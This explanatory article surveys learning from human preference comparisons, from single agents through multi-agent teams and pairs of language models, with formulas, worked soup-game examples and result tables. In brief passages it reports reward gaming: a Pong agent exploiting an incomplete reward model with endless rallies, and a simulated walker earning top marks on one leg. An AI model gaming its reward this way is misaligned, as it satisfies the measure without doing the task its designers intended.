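# Learning from human preferences: from watching a single agent to working in a team with it

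## How does an agent learn from a person who only watches?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a way to train an artificial agent without writing its goal as a formula. A person looks at two short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of comparisons, a program fits a scoring function to the answers, and the agent then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. The method suits goals that people can recognise but would struggle to specify or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

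Almost all of this work involves one agent and a person who only watches. But someone may want to judge a group of robots, or may be cooking, driving or assembling something alongside the agent they are judging. How much of the method still works in these cases depends on which of its steps rely on the person staying out of the task.

### States, actions and shared games

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of time steps. The state describes the situation at one step, and the action is what the agent does there. A policy is a rule that gives either a player's action in each situation or the probability of each possible action. The reward is a numerical grade for each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, often discounted so that later rewards count for a little less. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the expected return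 as high as possible.

When two players act in the same task, the outcome depends on their joint action, the pair of actions they choose. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, model a human and a robot as players in a game with identical payoffs. The next state and the single reward both receive depend on the current state and both players' actions. In game theory, a best response is the policy that does best against given policies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own.

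Researchers usually study such games in a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about cooks who must work together under time pressure. Two cooks move around a small grid. They fetch onions (in some versions tomatoes too), put three in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Both score when either serves a soup. The cooks cannot walk through each other, so they get in each other's way in a narrow kitchen. In one layout, a counter splits the room so that neither can make soup alone.

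A much smaller game keeps the central difficulty. Two cooks each decide, without talking, which soup to make, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner makes tomato | Partner makes onion |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook makes tomato** | 10 | 0 |
| **Cook makes onion** | 0 | 8 |

Tomato is the best response to tomato, and onion is the best response to onion, so both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. Onion with onion is one even though both cooks would be better off with tomato, because a cook who switches alone takes the team from 8 to 0. A cook who is unsure of the partner has to weigh the odds. If the partner makes tomato with probability *p*, tomato is worth 10*p* on average and onion 8(1 − *p*), so tomato is the better choice only when *p* is above 4/9. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both cooks pick tomato with probability exactly 4/9. It is worth a miserable 4.44.)

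### One round of training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form that most later work keeps. Their agent receives no reward from its environment and learns about the goal only from comparisons. They even removed the rule that ends an episode when a simulated robot falls over, because an early ending reveals something about the task. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the loop into four repeating phases: collecting behaviour, eliciting preferences, inferring the reward and optimising the policy.

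The agent starts with a random policy, and the program records what it does. The program cuts segments from these recordings, which are short stretches of states and actions, and picks two for the person to compare. The choice of pair matters because each answer takes the person's time. Christiano and colleagues fitted three scoring functions instead of one, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three functions' outputs differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and random pairs worked better in some tasks.

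An observer, a person who judges behaviour but takes no action in the task, then sees the two segments as video clips of one or two seconds. They can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they cannot compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. The paid contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds on average to answer.

The next step fits the reward model, a function that scores behaviour and then serves as the training reward. It gives every state and action a number. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of those numbers over the two segments. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, gives the probability that the observer prefers the first segment:

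$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings standing for the chance that one beats the other. The program adjusts the reward model to make the observer's actual answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all answers so far:

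$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the observer chose the first segment, these values are swapped if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second. The formula then gives a probability of 0.731 that the observer prefers the first. If they choose the first, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If they choose the second, it is −log 0.269, or 1.313. Training then adjusts the gap between the two returns in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the observer did not choose, which is 0.269 if they chose the first segment and 0.731 if they chose the second. The unexpected answer therefore has 2.7 times as much effect as the expected one, even if the observer chose it by mistake.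 Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.731 to 0.708 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

The formula uses only the difference between the returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.731, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, and the program has to normalise the rewards before using them.

Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's outputs in place of rewards from the environment. The improved policy produces new behaviour, the program cuts new segments from it, and the loop starts again. This repetition is necessary. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent exploited the omission. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned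 to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies.

### From button presses to comparisons

In earlier systems, the observer judged one behaviour at a time. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed a framework in which a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested it with members of the public pressing two keys. The agent fits a model of the trainer's signal and takes the action it predicts the trainer will like best. It does not add up future approval, as a reinforcement learner would. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences, so the key press is a direct label on what the agent has just done. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acts about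 every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to mark single actions. The program therefore spread each signal over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way. By the third game, their agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. The nearest earlier method in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared 5 by that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. The human signal therefore sped up early learning but did not lead to the highest eventual scores.

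Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag introduced comparisons in 2011 because they wanted to train swarms of robots. The desired behaviour belonged to the swarm as a whole, so nobody could demonstrate it or write a reward for the individual robot, but an expert could still watch a swarm and judge it. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a method in which the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and searches for a better policy. The 2012 work added a way to choose the next demonstration. Many scoring functions are compatible with a handful of rankings, so the program looks for the policy with the best expected outcome averaged over those functions. On Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, the agent needed about 15 rankings to match a method that had started with an expert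 demonstration. The "expert" in these tests was a program, so the results show how little information the algorithm needs but not how well it works with a person.

In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues argue that in many real domains, numerical feedback either does not exist or designers make it up to satisfy the algorithm. Their approach builds on an earlier conference paper by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, and compares actions instead of whole policies. The agent tries each action in a given state, continues to the end, and learns to rank the actions by their outcomes. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also in 2012, compared short segments of behavior. Christiano and colleagues say they closely followed that work in how they ask for preferences, though Wilson's team used artificial answers and assumed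 that the reward measures the distance from some unknown target policy.

The 2017 work added scale. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 answers from a person worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results varied more on seven Atari games, for which the researchers collected 5,500 answers each. The agent trained by people failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the real score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which let the agent improve gradually. For goals without an existing reward, the researchers gave the feedback themselves: 900 answers for a robot that does repeated backflips, 800 for one that runs on one leg, and about 1,300 for a car that keeps level with the traffic. Giving 5,000 answers took about five hours, or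 about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

Christiano and colleagues also ran each task with a simulated teacher, a program that replaces the person and labels preferences using a known reward. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on labels from real people did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers suspected that the human labels were less effective because of mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and uneven working hours that bunched the labels together.

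### Getting more out of each answer

Three later methods reduce the number of questions the person has to answer. They share most of the components described above. They are also important beyond their own results because Bhambri and colleagues later applied all three to an agent that works with a teammate.

An observer has little basis for choosing between two clips of an agent acting at random. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) therefore let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this period, its reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states it has already visited, so the reward is higher when it goes somewhere new. PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour, because stored rewards become outdated as the reward model changes.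 To avoid wasting earlier data, PEBBLE stores every step and recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A modernised version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward counterpart with as many as 2,100. Lee and colleagues then did the judging themselves and taught a robot to do a backflip with 50 answers. They also found a simulated walker that earned top marks from a hand-written reward while using only one leg, and 200 comparisons were enough to train one that walked on both. (People who designed the algorithm are presumably better than average at answering its questions.)

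*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) has the reward model label some pairs itself. When the model is at least 99% confident of the answer for a pair that no one has judged, or 99.9% in some tasks, the program adds that answer to the training data as though the observer had given it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these thresholds correspond to gaps in predicted return of about 4.6 and 6.9. A threshold of 95% did worse. SURF also crops both segments of a judged pair to shorter stretches of equal length and keeps the label, assuming that the person would still prefer the same clip after a little trimming. In Window Open, a robot-arm task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to do as well as training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

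The third idea changes what the agent explores. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) introduces RUNE, which trains three reward models from different random starting points. The agent's reward is the average of their predictions plus a small bonus where they disagree, measured by the standard deviation. Disagreement suggests that few answers so far bear on that kind of behaviour, so the bonus steers the agent towards behaviour worth asking about. The bonus shrinks as training goes on. In the robot task Sweep Into, with 10,000 comparisons, PEBBLE had a success rate of 0.8 and PEBBLE with RUNE had 1.0. Each figure averages five runs, and the gap could reflect a single failed run, since four successes and one complete failure would give PEBBLE's mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 0.4. RUNE improved results on nearly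 every task, which is better evidence than the size of any single gap.

### Programs in place of people

All three methods earned their headline numbers with a simulated teacher that never errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, thought this unrealistic and built a benchmark around teachers with faults. Each starts from the true reward of the task and departs from perfect judgement in one way:

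| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher true return |
| Stoc | Draws its answer at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both segments are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the two returns are close |
| Myopic | Weights the end of the clip most, by a factor of 0.9 per step |

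With a discount factor of 0.9, the myopic teacher gives very little weight to the early steps of a long segment. In a segment of 50 steps, the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last.

PEBBLE and the modernised 2017 method both did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that skip or call ties. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, skips and ties even led to better results than perfect labels. Both methods often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, the two teachers that give wrong answers. This fits the loss function, in which a wrong label changes the reward model most where the model was right. Softening all the labels slightly, the standard remedy, did not help. Later work on noisy labels, including *RIME* (2024), uses the same family of teachers.

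Lee and colleagues point out that a teacher with only one of these faults may not resemble a real person, and that researchers can combine them. Even then, the teacher has one reward function, which the designer fixed in advance, and it never takes part in the task.

### Language models

Language models are probably the largest use of the observer method today. In 2021 Lee and colleagues cited two projects that had used people's comparisons to fine-tune GPT-3 for summarising texts and whole books, and the method is much the same in 2026. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next piece of text is the action, and the language model is the policy. Annotators are observers in the full sense, because they only read two finished responses to one prompt and choose between them. Developers fit a reward model to the choices and train the language model to score well on it, usually with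 a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some developers drop the separate reward model and apply the comparison loss to the probabilities that the language model itself assigns to the two responses. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar shortcut for agents that act in sequences of states, replacing the exponentiated return with the policy's own likelihood of producing each trajectory, raised to a power. Human comparisons are no longer the only source of feedback. Other models supply many of the labels, and in mathematics and programming developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check.

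### What the observer setting assumes

The loop works as described only if four things hold.

1. The judge does not affect what happens. Christiano and colleagues note that their set-up is a special case of a two-player game in which a human and a robot both pursue the human's reward, with the restriction that the human may do nothing except state preferences. The next state then depends on the agent's action alone, and the agent can practise for millions of steps while the observer is asleep. Bhambri and colleagues observe that a human teammate, a person who acts in the same task and whose preferences define the team's goal, would have to play through all those steps too, or the program would have to imagine their part.

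2. The preferences are fixed. A single reward function has to account for every label from the first hour to the last. Knox and Stone doubted this from the start. They suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and although they did not test the idea, they chose a learning algorithm that could follow a moving target. The later methods pool old and new answers in one database.

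3. Labels do not depend on the current policy. The same two clips should get the same answer whatever the agent has since learned to do, or there would be little sense in keeping old answers and rescoring old experience with them (even B-Pref's Equal teacher, in the version that *RIME* describes, bends this a little, since its threshold for a tie grows with the current policy's average return).

4. One learner is responsible for what the observer sees. If a clip is good, the agent's actions made it good, and the policy update can reinforce them. Akrour and colleagues' swarm was already an awkward case, because the expert ranked what many robots did together. The two cooks are a worse one. An observer who watches one make tomato soup and the other onion will dislike the clip, and rightly, since it is worth 0. But neither soup was wrong in itself, and the label contains nothing about which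 cook should have done otherwise.

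## What changes when the observer judges a team instead of one agent?

If the observer stays outside the task and only the number of agents changes, most of the loop stays the same. A segment now records what every member of the team does, and the reward model scores all their actions together at each step.

An observer's judgment of a team doesn't show which member earned it. A team can also behave in far more ways than a single agent, so the same number of comparisons covers less of its possible behavior. Research on these problems is young, and Mattson (2026) notes in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* that earlier work has mostly dealt with single agents. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) had to make their own data for *O-MAPL* because there were no datasets of people's comparisons for multi-agent tasks. They used rules and a language model to produce the labels, and the other main experiments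 below also used programs in place of people.

### One label, several explanations

Take two clips of the cooks. In the first, cook A carries onions to the pot while cook B fetches a dish. In the second, A wanders about and B stands in front of the serving hatch. Suppose that observers choose the first clip 88% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a gap of 2 between the returns. Suppose also that the team's return is the sum of one part from each cook. Many divisions of the 2 points explain the answers equally well:

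| A's share of the gap | B's share of the gap | Predicted choice of the first clip | Prediction if only A's behaviour differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | −3 | 88% | 99% |

The last column concerns a new pair of clips. B blocks the hatch in both, and A carries onions in only one. B's contribution cancels out, so the answers depend only on A's, and the four explanations predict different answers. Credit assignment, working out how much each member contributed, is easy with pairs like this, but they are rare in recorded play, where everyone usually does something different from one clip to the next.

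Even a perfect set of such pairs may not give each action a fixed value. In the soup game, a cook who switches from onion to tomato raises the team's score by 10 if the partner is making tomato and lowers it by 8 if the partner is making onion. Adding separate scores for the two cooks can't reproduce these results, because the two matching combinations would then have the same total as the two mismatched ones, when their total is actually 18 higher.

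The team label can also be wrong for an individual agent. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example with three agents in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*. The observer rightly prefers the first of two segments, although the third agent did better in the second. Training on the team label alone will steer the third agent away from its better performance. Kou and colleagues expect this problem in recordings of robots whose human operators differ in skill.

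### Dividing the credit inside the reward model

One response is to keep the observer's question the same and build a reward model that can divide credit among the agents. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cascade of Transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, which compute how strongly each part of the input bears on the others. The cascade covers both time and the members of the team. As Kou and colleagues describe it, the model represents a preference as a weighted sum of rewards for each agent at each moment. A decisive step can therefore count for more than a routine one, and the score for one agent's action can depend on what the others were doing.

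This costs the observer no extra effort. But a model that can represent the right division can represent wrong ones too, and it would fit any row of the table above. What it learns therefore depends on whether the data happen to contain enough variation in individual behaviour. Zhu and colleagues report substantial improvements on cooperative tasks and a learned reward that closely resembles the one experts had written. Kou and colleagues were less successful with the same model. In one scenario of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a team of units fights a computer-controlled army, they plotted its rewards against the true ones and found that it had not recovered them. One scenario is thin evidence against the method, but it does show that the structure alone guarantees nothing. (There is little evidence about human judges here either: Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving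 LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, cite Zhu's work as a precedent for generating labels from a programmed reward.)

Kou and colleagues collect a label for each agent as well as one for the team. Each agent's label records which of two segments that agent did better in. They contrast this with DPM, an earlier method in which the language model GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions against each other at every time step. For three agents and segments of 50 steps, DPM needs 300 comparisons for each pair of segments, while Kou's method needs three besides the team label. Their predictor, trained on both kinds of label, produces a weight for each agent, which lets the policy learn from an agent that performed well in a losing team.

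### Value decomposition

Bui and colleagues divide long-run value instead of reward. In reinforcement learning, the value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the team can expect if it takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the value of the state before anyone has chosen. The reward for a step is what remains of $Q$ after subtracting the discounted value of the next state, $s'$:

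$$r(s,a) = Q_{tot}(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_{tot}(s')]$$

Bui and colleagues put the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward. The program can then fit $Q_{tot}$ to the comparisons directly and needs no separate reward model. Next, they build the team's value from individual ones:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(o_i,a_i) + b, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Here $q_i$ depends only on what agent *i* observes and does. A program learns the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ centrally, and combines individual state values into $V_{tot}$ in the same way. Since no weight is negative, an increase in one agent's individual value never lowers the team's. Bui and colleagues prove that this linear mixture keeps the preference objective concave in the individual values and in the weights, so neither update can get stuck on a lower peak. A mixture with a second layer loses this property.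 (With fixed weights, the formula could not represent the soup table. In the version they ran, the weights vary with the joint observation and action, which gives it more room.)

Because the agents must eventually act on their own, each learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that were part of a valuable joint action. The weight is $e^{(Q_{tot}-V_{tot})/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how closely the team stays to the recorded behaviour. Bui and colleagues prove that training the agents separately in this way solves the joint imitation problem as well as any team of agents that choose independently can.

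Whether the cooks choose independently matters when there are two good ways to coordinate. Suppose the data contain all four soup combinations equally often, the estimated values are exact, and $\beta$ is 1. Each cook then learns to make tomato with probability 0.88. Because they choose separately, they make different soups 21% of the time and average 7.9, slightly less than if they always made onion. With $\beta$ at 0.5, they make different soups only 3.5% of the time and average 9.6, but training relies more heavily on the estimated values, which in practice contain errors.

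For the StarCraft tests, Bui and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs of trajectories per task from teams of different quality. A simple rule labelled the trajectory from the better team's dataset as the winner. Averaged over the 19 tasks, the win rates were:

| Method | Mean win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred trajectories | 25.8% |
| Each agent learns alone from the team's label | 22.8% |
| Fit a reward model, then train the team on it | 24.4% |
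| Add individual values with equal weights | 32.5% |
| O-MAPL, with learned weights | 35.1% |

Agents that treated the team's label as a judgment of their own individual behavior did worse than plain imitation in 14 of the 19 tasks. Adding up the agents' individual values improved scores by nearly 10 points over having each agent learn alone, and learning how much weight to give each agent added only about 3 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from applying the label to the team as a whole, and much less came from estimating which agents matter most.

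Bui and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the pairs from written descriptions of details such as each unit's health and position. With these labels, O-MAPL's mean win rate rose to 38.5%, and it improved on 18 of the 19 tasks. The rule probably mislabelled more pairs, since it always ranks the better team's dataset higher, even when the weaker team had a good game.

### A separate teacher for each agent

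If pairs that isolate one agent are so informative, it seems natural to ask about each agent separately. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, propose MAGPIE, which gives each agent its own teacher. Each teacher compares segments of team behaviour but judges only its agent's contribution, including how well that agent works with the others. The program fits one reward model per teacher, adds up their outputs and trains the team on the total. This suits teams whose members do different jobs, because nobody has to decide whether a goalkeeper played better than a striker.

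Mu and colleagues first analyse an idealised procedure that tries changing one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. It keeps a change if that agent's teacher prefers the result, then moves to the next agent, and continues until no teacher approves any further change. The main assumption is that a teacher prefers a change exactly when it raises the whole team's expected return. Every accepted change is then an improvement, and since a finite task has only finitely many deterministic policies, the procedure must stop. At that point, no agent can raise the team's expected return by changing its policy alone, so the team has reached a Nash equilibrium.

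The procedure may still stop at a poor result. If both cooks start with onion, each teacher rejects its own cook switching to tomato alone, so the procedure stops at 8 although 10 is available. It also stops at 8 if A starts with tomato, B starts with onion, and the procedure considers A first. A then switches to onion, which raises the payoff from 0 to 8, and no further change by one cook helps. Two of the four possible starting points therefore end at 8.

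The practical version of MAGPIE trains all the agents together on the summed reward, so it could in principle change both cooks at once. Mu and colleagues prove that any joint policy that maximises this sum is a Nash equilibrium of the true task. They assume perfect reward models, and also that when an agent improves by its own teacher's standard, the gain outweighs any loss by the other teachers' standards. These assumptions still allow the cooks to end up making the worse soup, onion. If both teachers score onion with onion at 2, tomato with tomato at 1, and any mismatch at 0, they rank every change by a single cook correctly, yet the sum is highest for onion. To prevent this, the teachers would also need to rank the two matching pairs correctly, which means comparing outcomes where both cooks act differently. Comparisons that change only one cook's action are the best for separating credit,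 but they don't help in choosing between equilibria.

With finite data, the guarantee becomes approximate. If each of the *n* reward models is wrong by at most $\epsilon_r$ at any step, an agent may still be able to gain up to

$$\epsilon = \frac{2n\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing its policy. For three agents and the discount factor of 0.99 that Mu and colleagues use, this is 600 times the error in one step. An error of 0.01 would allow a gain of 6 in a task where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many.

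Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three small simulated tasks, using hand-written rules as the teachers. In one task, three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. Another is a phone production line with an agent in charge of each of its three stages. MAGPIE did about as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, though slightly worse on the landmark task. This shows that separate judgements can add up to a usable signal, but the result depended heavily on the rules, and writing three rules like those for the production line comes close to writing the team's reward. The rule for the first stage, for example, rewards the output of the whole line as well as the stage's own efficiency, and penalises overflow at the next stage.

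MAGPIE also beat two methods, including Zhu's, that learn from labels on the whole team. But Mu and colleagues gave these methods a random label whenever the agents' individual preferences conflicted, to imitate a person overwhelmed by information. A person watching a complicated team may well be that unreliable, but Mu and colleagues assumed this rather than testing it, so their experiment cannot show that asking about each agent works better than asking about the team.

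### Which behaviour the comparisons must cover

Dividing the credit correctly does not help if the data leave out the behaviour that matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask what a fixed set of comparisons must contain in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The players may have different goals, so each pair of trajectories has a separate label for each player, and the program searches for a Nash equilibrium.

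They write $U_D(\pi)$ for the uncertainty that dataset $D$ leaves about the rewards and state changes that the joint policy $\pi$ would encounter. For an equilibrium $\pi^*$, they define three kinds of coverage:

| Coverage | Quantity that must be small | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U_D(\pi^*)$ | The equilibrium |
| Unilateral | $\max_{i,\pi_i} U_D(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ | The equilibrium and every change from it by one player |
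| Uniform | $\max_{\pi} U_D(\pi)$ | Every joint policy |

In the middle row, player *i* may follow any policy $\pi_i$ while the others keep to their equilibrium policies. If three players have ten policies each, the three definitions involve 1, 28 and 1,000 joint policies.

Zhang and colleagues prove in their first theorem that single-policy coverage is not enough. The proof uses two small games in which one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and the column player pays the row player the amount in that cell.

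| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, up is always better for the row player and left is always better for the column player, so the equilibrium is up with left. In game 2, it is down with right. Both of these outcomes are worth 0.5 in both games. If the data contain only these two outcomes, each label is a fair coin toss in either game, so no algorithm can distinguish the games. For any pair of policies an algorithm might choose, we can add up what each player could gain by switching alone. This total in game 1 plus the total in game 2 is exactly 1, so the total must be at least 0.5 in one of them.

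The second theorem shows that unilateral coverage is enough. For each candidate joint policy, the algorithm in the proof makes an optimistic estimate of what each player could get by switching and a pessimistic estimate of what the player gets now. It chooses the policy with the smallest total difference between these estimates. If the data cover the equilibrium and all changes by one player, the two estimates are close at the equilibrium, so the chosen policy is nearly an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm takes too much computation to run in practice.

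The negative theorem covers games in which players may have conflicting goals, and its two examples are games of pure conflict. It does not apply in the same way to a cooperative team if a central program trains all the agents on one shared reward, the agents all see the full state, and the data cover the team's best joint policy. The program can then treat the team as one large agent that chooses joint actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work has proved that coverage of the optimal policy is enough for a single agent, using algorithms that assume the worst about anything uncertain. They do not analyze cooperative teams, but the soup game shows why the argument should carry over. If the data contain only the two matching pairs, a cautious program learns that tomato is better and chooses it without data on what the mismatches are worth.

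The data must cover the best joint policy. If they cover only an inferior equilibrium, the program may be unable to distinguish it from another joint policy that looks equally good but from which one player could gain by deviating. The data must also include worse behaviour to compare with the best, because comparisons reveal only differences.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how much this variety can matter. For Overcooked, they collected 960 trajectories from pairs of trained cooks, half-trained cooks and cooks acting at random, and mixed them in four ways. A simulated teacher produced the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true returns.

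| Mixture | Two experts | Expert with half-trained cook | Two half-trained cooks | Two random cooks | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 480 | 240 | 0 | 240 | 221.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 720 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 35.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The dataset containing only expert play gave nearly the worst possible result. In the two middle rows, replacing 240 expert trajectories with ones in which a single cook was weaker raised the return from 35.3 to 221.8. The Mix-Expert runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55.2, but a second learning algorithm gave a similar pattern, with returns of 239.3, 215.0, 50.3 and 1.1.

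These results fit the credit problem. The cooks in mixed pairs differ in skill, so the comparisons contain some information about how one cook's mistakes hurt the team. The results do not confirm the negative theorem, since the cooks share a goal and the expert data presumably contain very good joint behaviour. In Reference, a simpler communication task, adding mixed pairs made no difference (−18.8 with or without them). Expert play alone was again much worse (−29.0), and the reward model trained only on it gave no useful signal.

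Zhang and colleagues also penalise actions that are rare in the data, because a reward model can be badly wrong about behaviour missing from its training data. Without this penalty, the Overcooked team scored 0 even on the most varied dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also had trouble assigning credit over time. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only a segment's total reward, so a model that puts the whole reward on the last step fits the labels as well as one that spreads it out. The agent learns much less easily from a single late reward, so they penalise sudden jumps in reward between neighbouring steps. This raised the return in Reference from −21.9 to −18.9, but the penalty was not needed in Overcooked.

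### Teams of language models

A fixed dataset is especially limiting when the agents do not yet know how to cooperate, because recordings of them contain few examples of cooperation for an observer to choose. Liu and colleagues studied this in September 2026 with pairs of small language models. In a summarising task, one model writes a short summary and the other a detailed one. In a programming task, one writes a helper function and the other writes a main function that should call it. The other two tasks are calling software tools and planning a trip.

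Programmed scoring rules supplied all the labels. For the summaries, the rules check relative length, vocabulary and the use of linking words, but not accuracy. High scores therefore show that the models learned to produce what the rules reward, but a human reader might score the same output differently.

In each round of their method, MAPL, the program collects 20 pairs of joint solutions, labels the better one in each pair, and keeps the four pairs whose winners have the highest true scores. An observer who only compares solutions within pairs could not select those four, so Liu and colleagues suggest using a learned reward or some other measure in place of the true score. In the first round, both solutions in a pair come from the team itself. In later rounds, one comes from the team and the other from a comparator, which is a second set of models, such as a copy of the current team.

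Liu and colleagues then train the team in one of two ways. In the first, they fit a reward model and use it to score four joint attempts at each task. Each model becomes more likely to repeat its own part of the attempts that scored above average. All the models get the same credit for an attempt, so if a model does well but its partner does poorly, its good work may be reinforced only when it recurs in attempts that score better. The second way skips the reward model and directly makes the winning joint solutions more likely relative to the losing ones.

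The table gives results in percent for pairs of models that each see only their own instructions:

| Training | Summary score | Programming tests passed | Correct tool calls | Trips that pass basic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| True reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Reward model from comparisons | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Directly from comparisons | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
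| Reward model, comparator sees everything | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
| Directly, comparator sees everything | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MAPL approaches the performance of training on the true reward. That is fair for the summaries, but the models trained on comparisons had a pass rate on the programming tests at least 10 points lower than those trained on the true reward, and made at most about half as many correct tool calls. Their closest result on travel, 76.4%, came from a single larger model that could see both sets of instructions. The programming evaluation had only 16 problems, so each problem is worth about 6 points.

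Fresh comparisons usually helped more than old ones. Liu and colleagues tested collecting all 80 pairs before training against collecting 20 in each of four rounds. Collecting them in rounds raised the programming result from 46.4% to 59.7% with a reward model and from 23.0% to 58.5% without one. Results for tool calls and summaries also improved. Only direct training on travel did worse, falling from 46.8% to 43.2%.

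Collecting more pairs in advance did not solve the programming problem. However many Liu and colleagues collected, one model ended up doing all the work and the other did nothing. This resembles the onion with onion case. A helper function is useful only if one model writes it and the other calls it, so neither model gains by trying to cooperate alone. The models cooperated so rarely before training that the data contained few better examples to prefer.

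Adding a third model had mixed effects. With a reward model, correct tool calls fell from 22.7% to 18.4%, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to harder credit assignment and partly to the longer text the reward model had to process. On the travel task, where they split one job into restaurants and sightseeing, the result rose from 70.5% to 72.6%.

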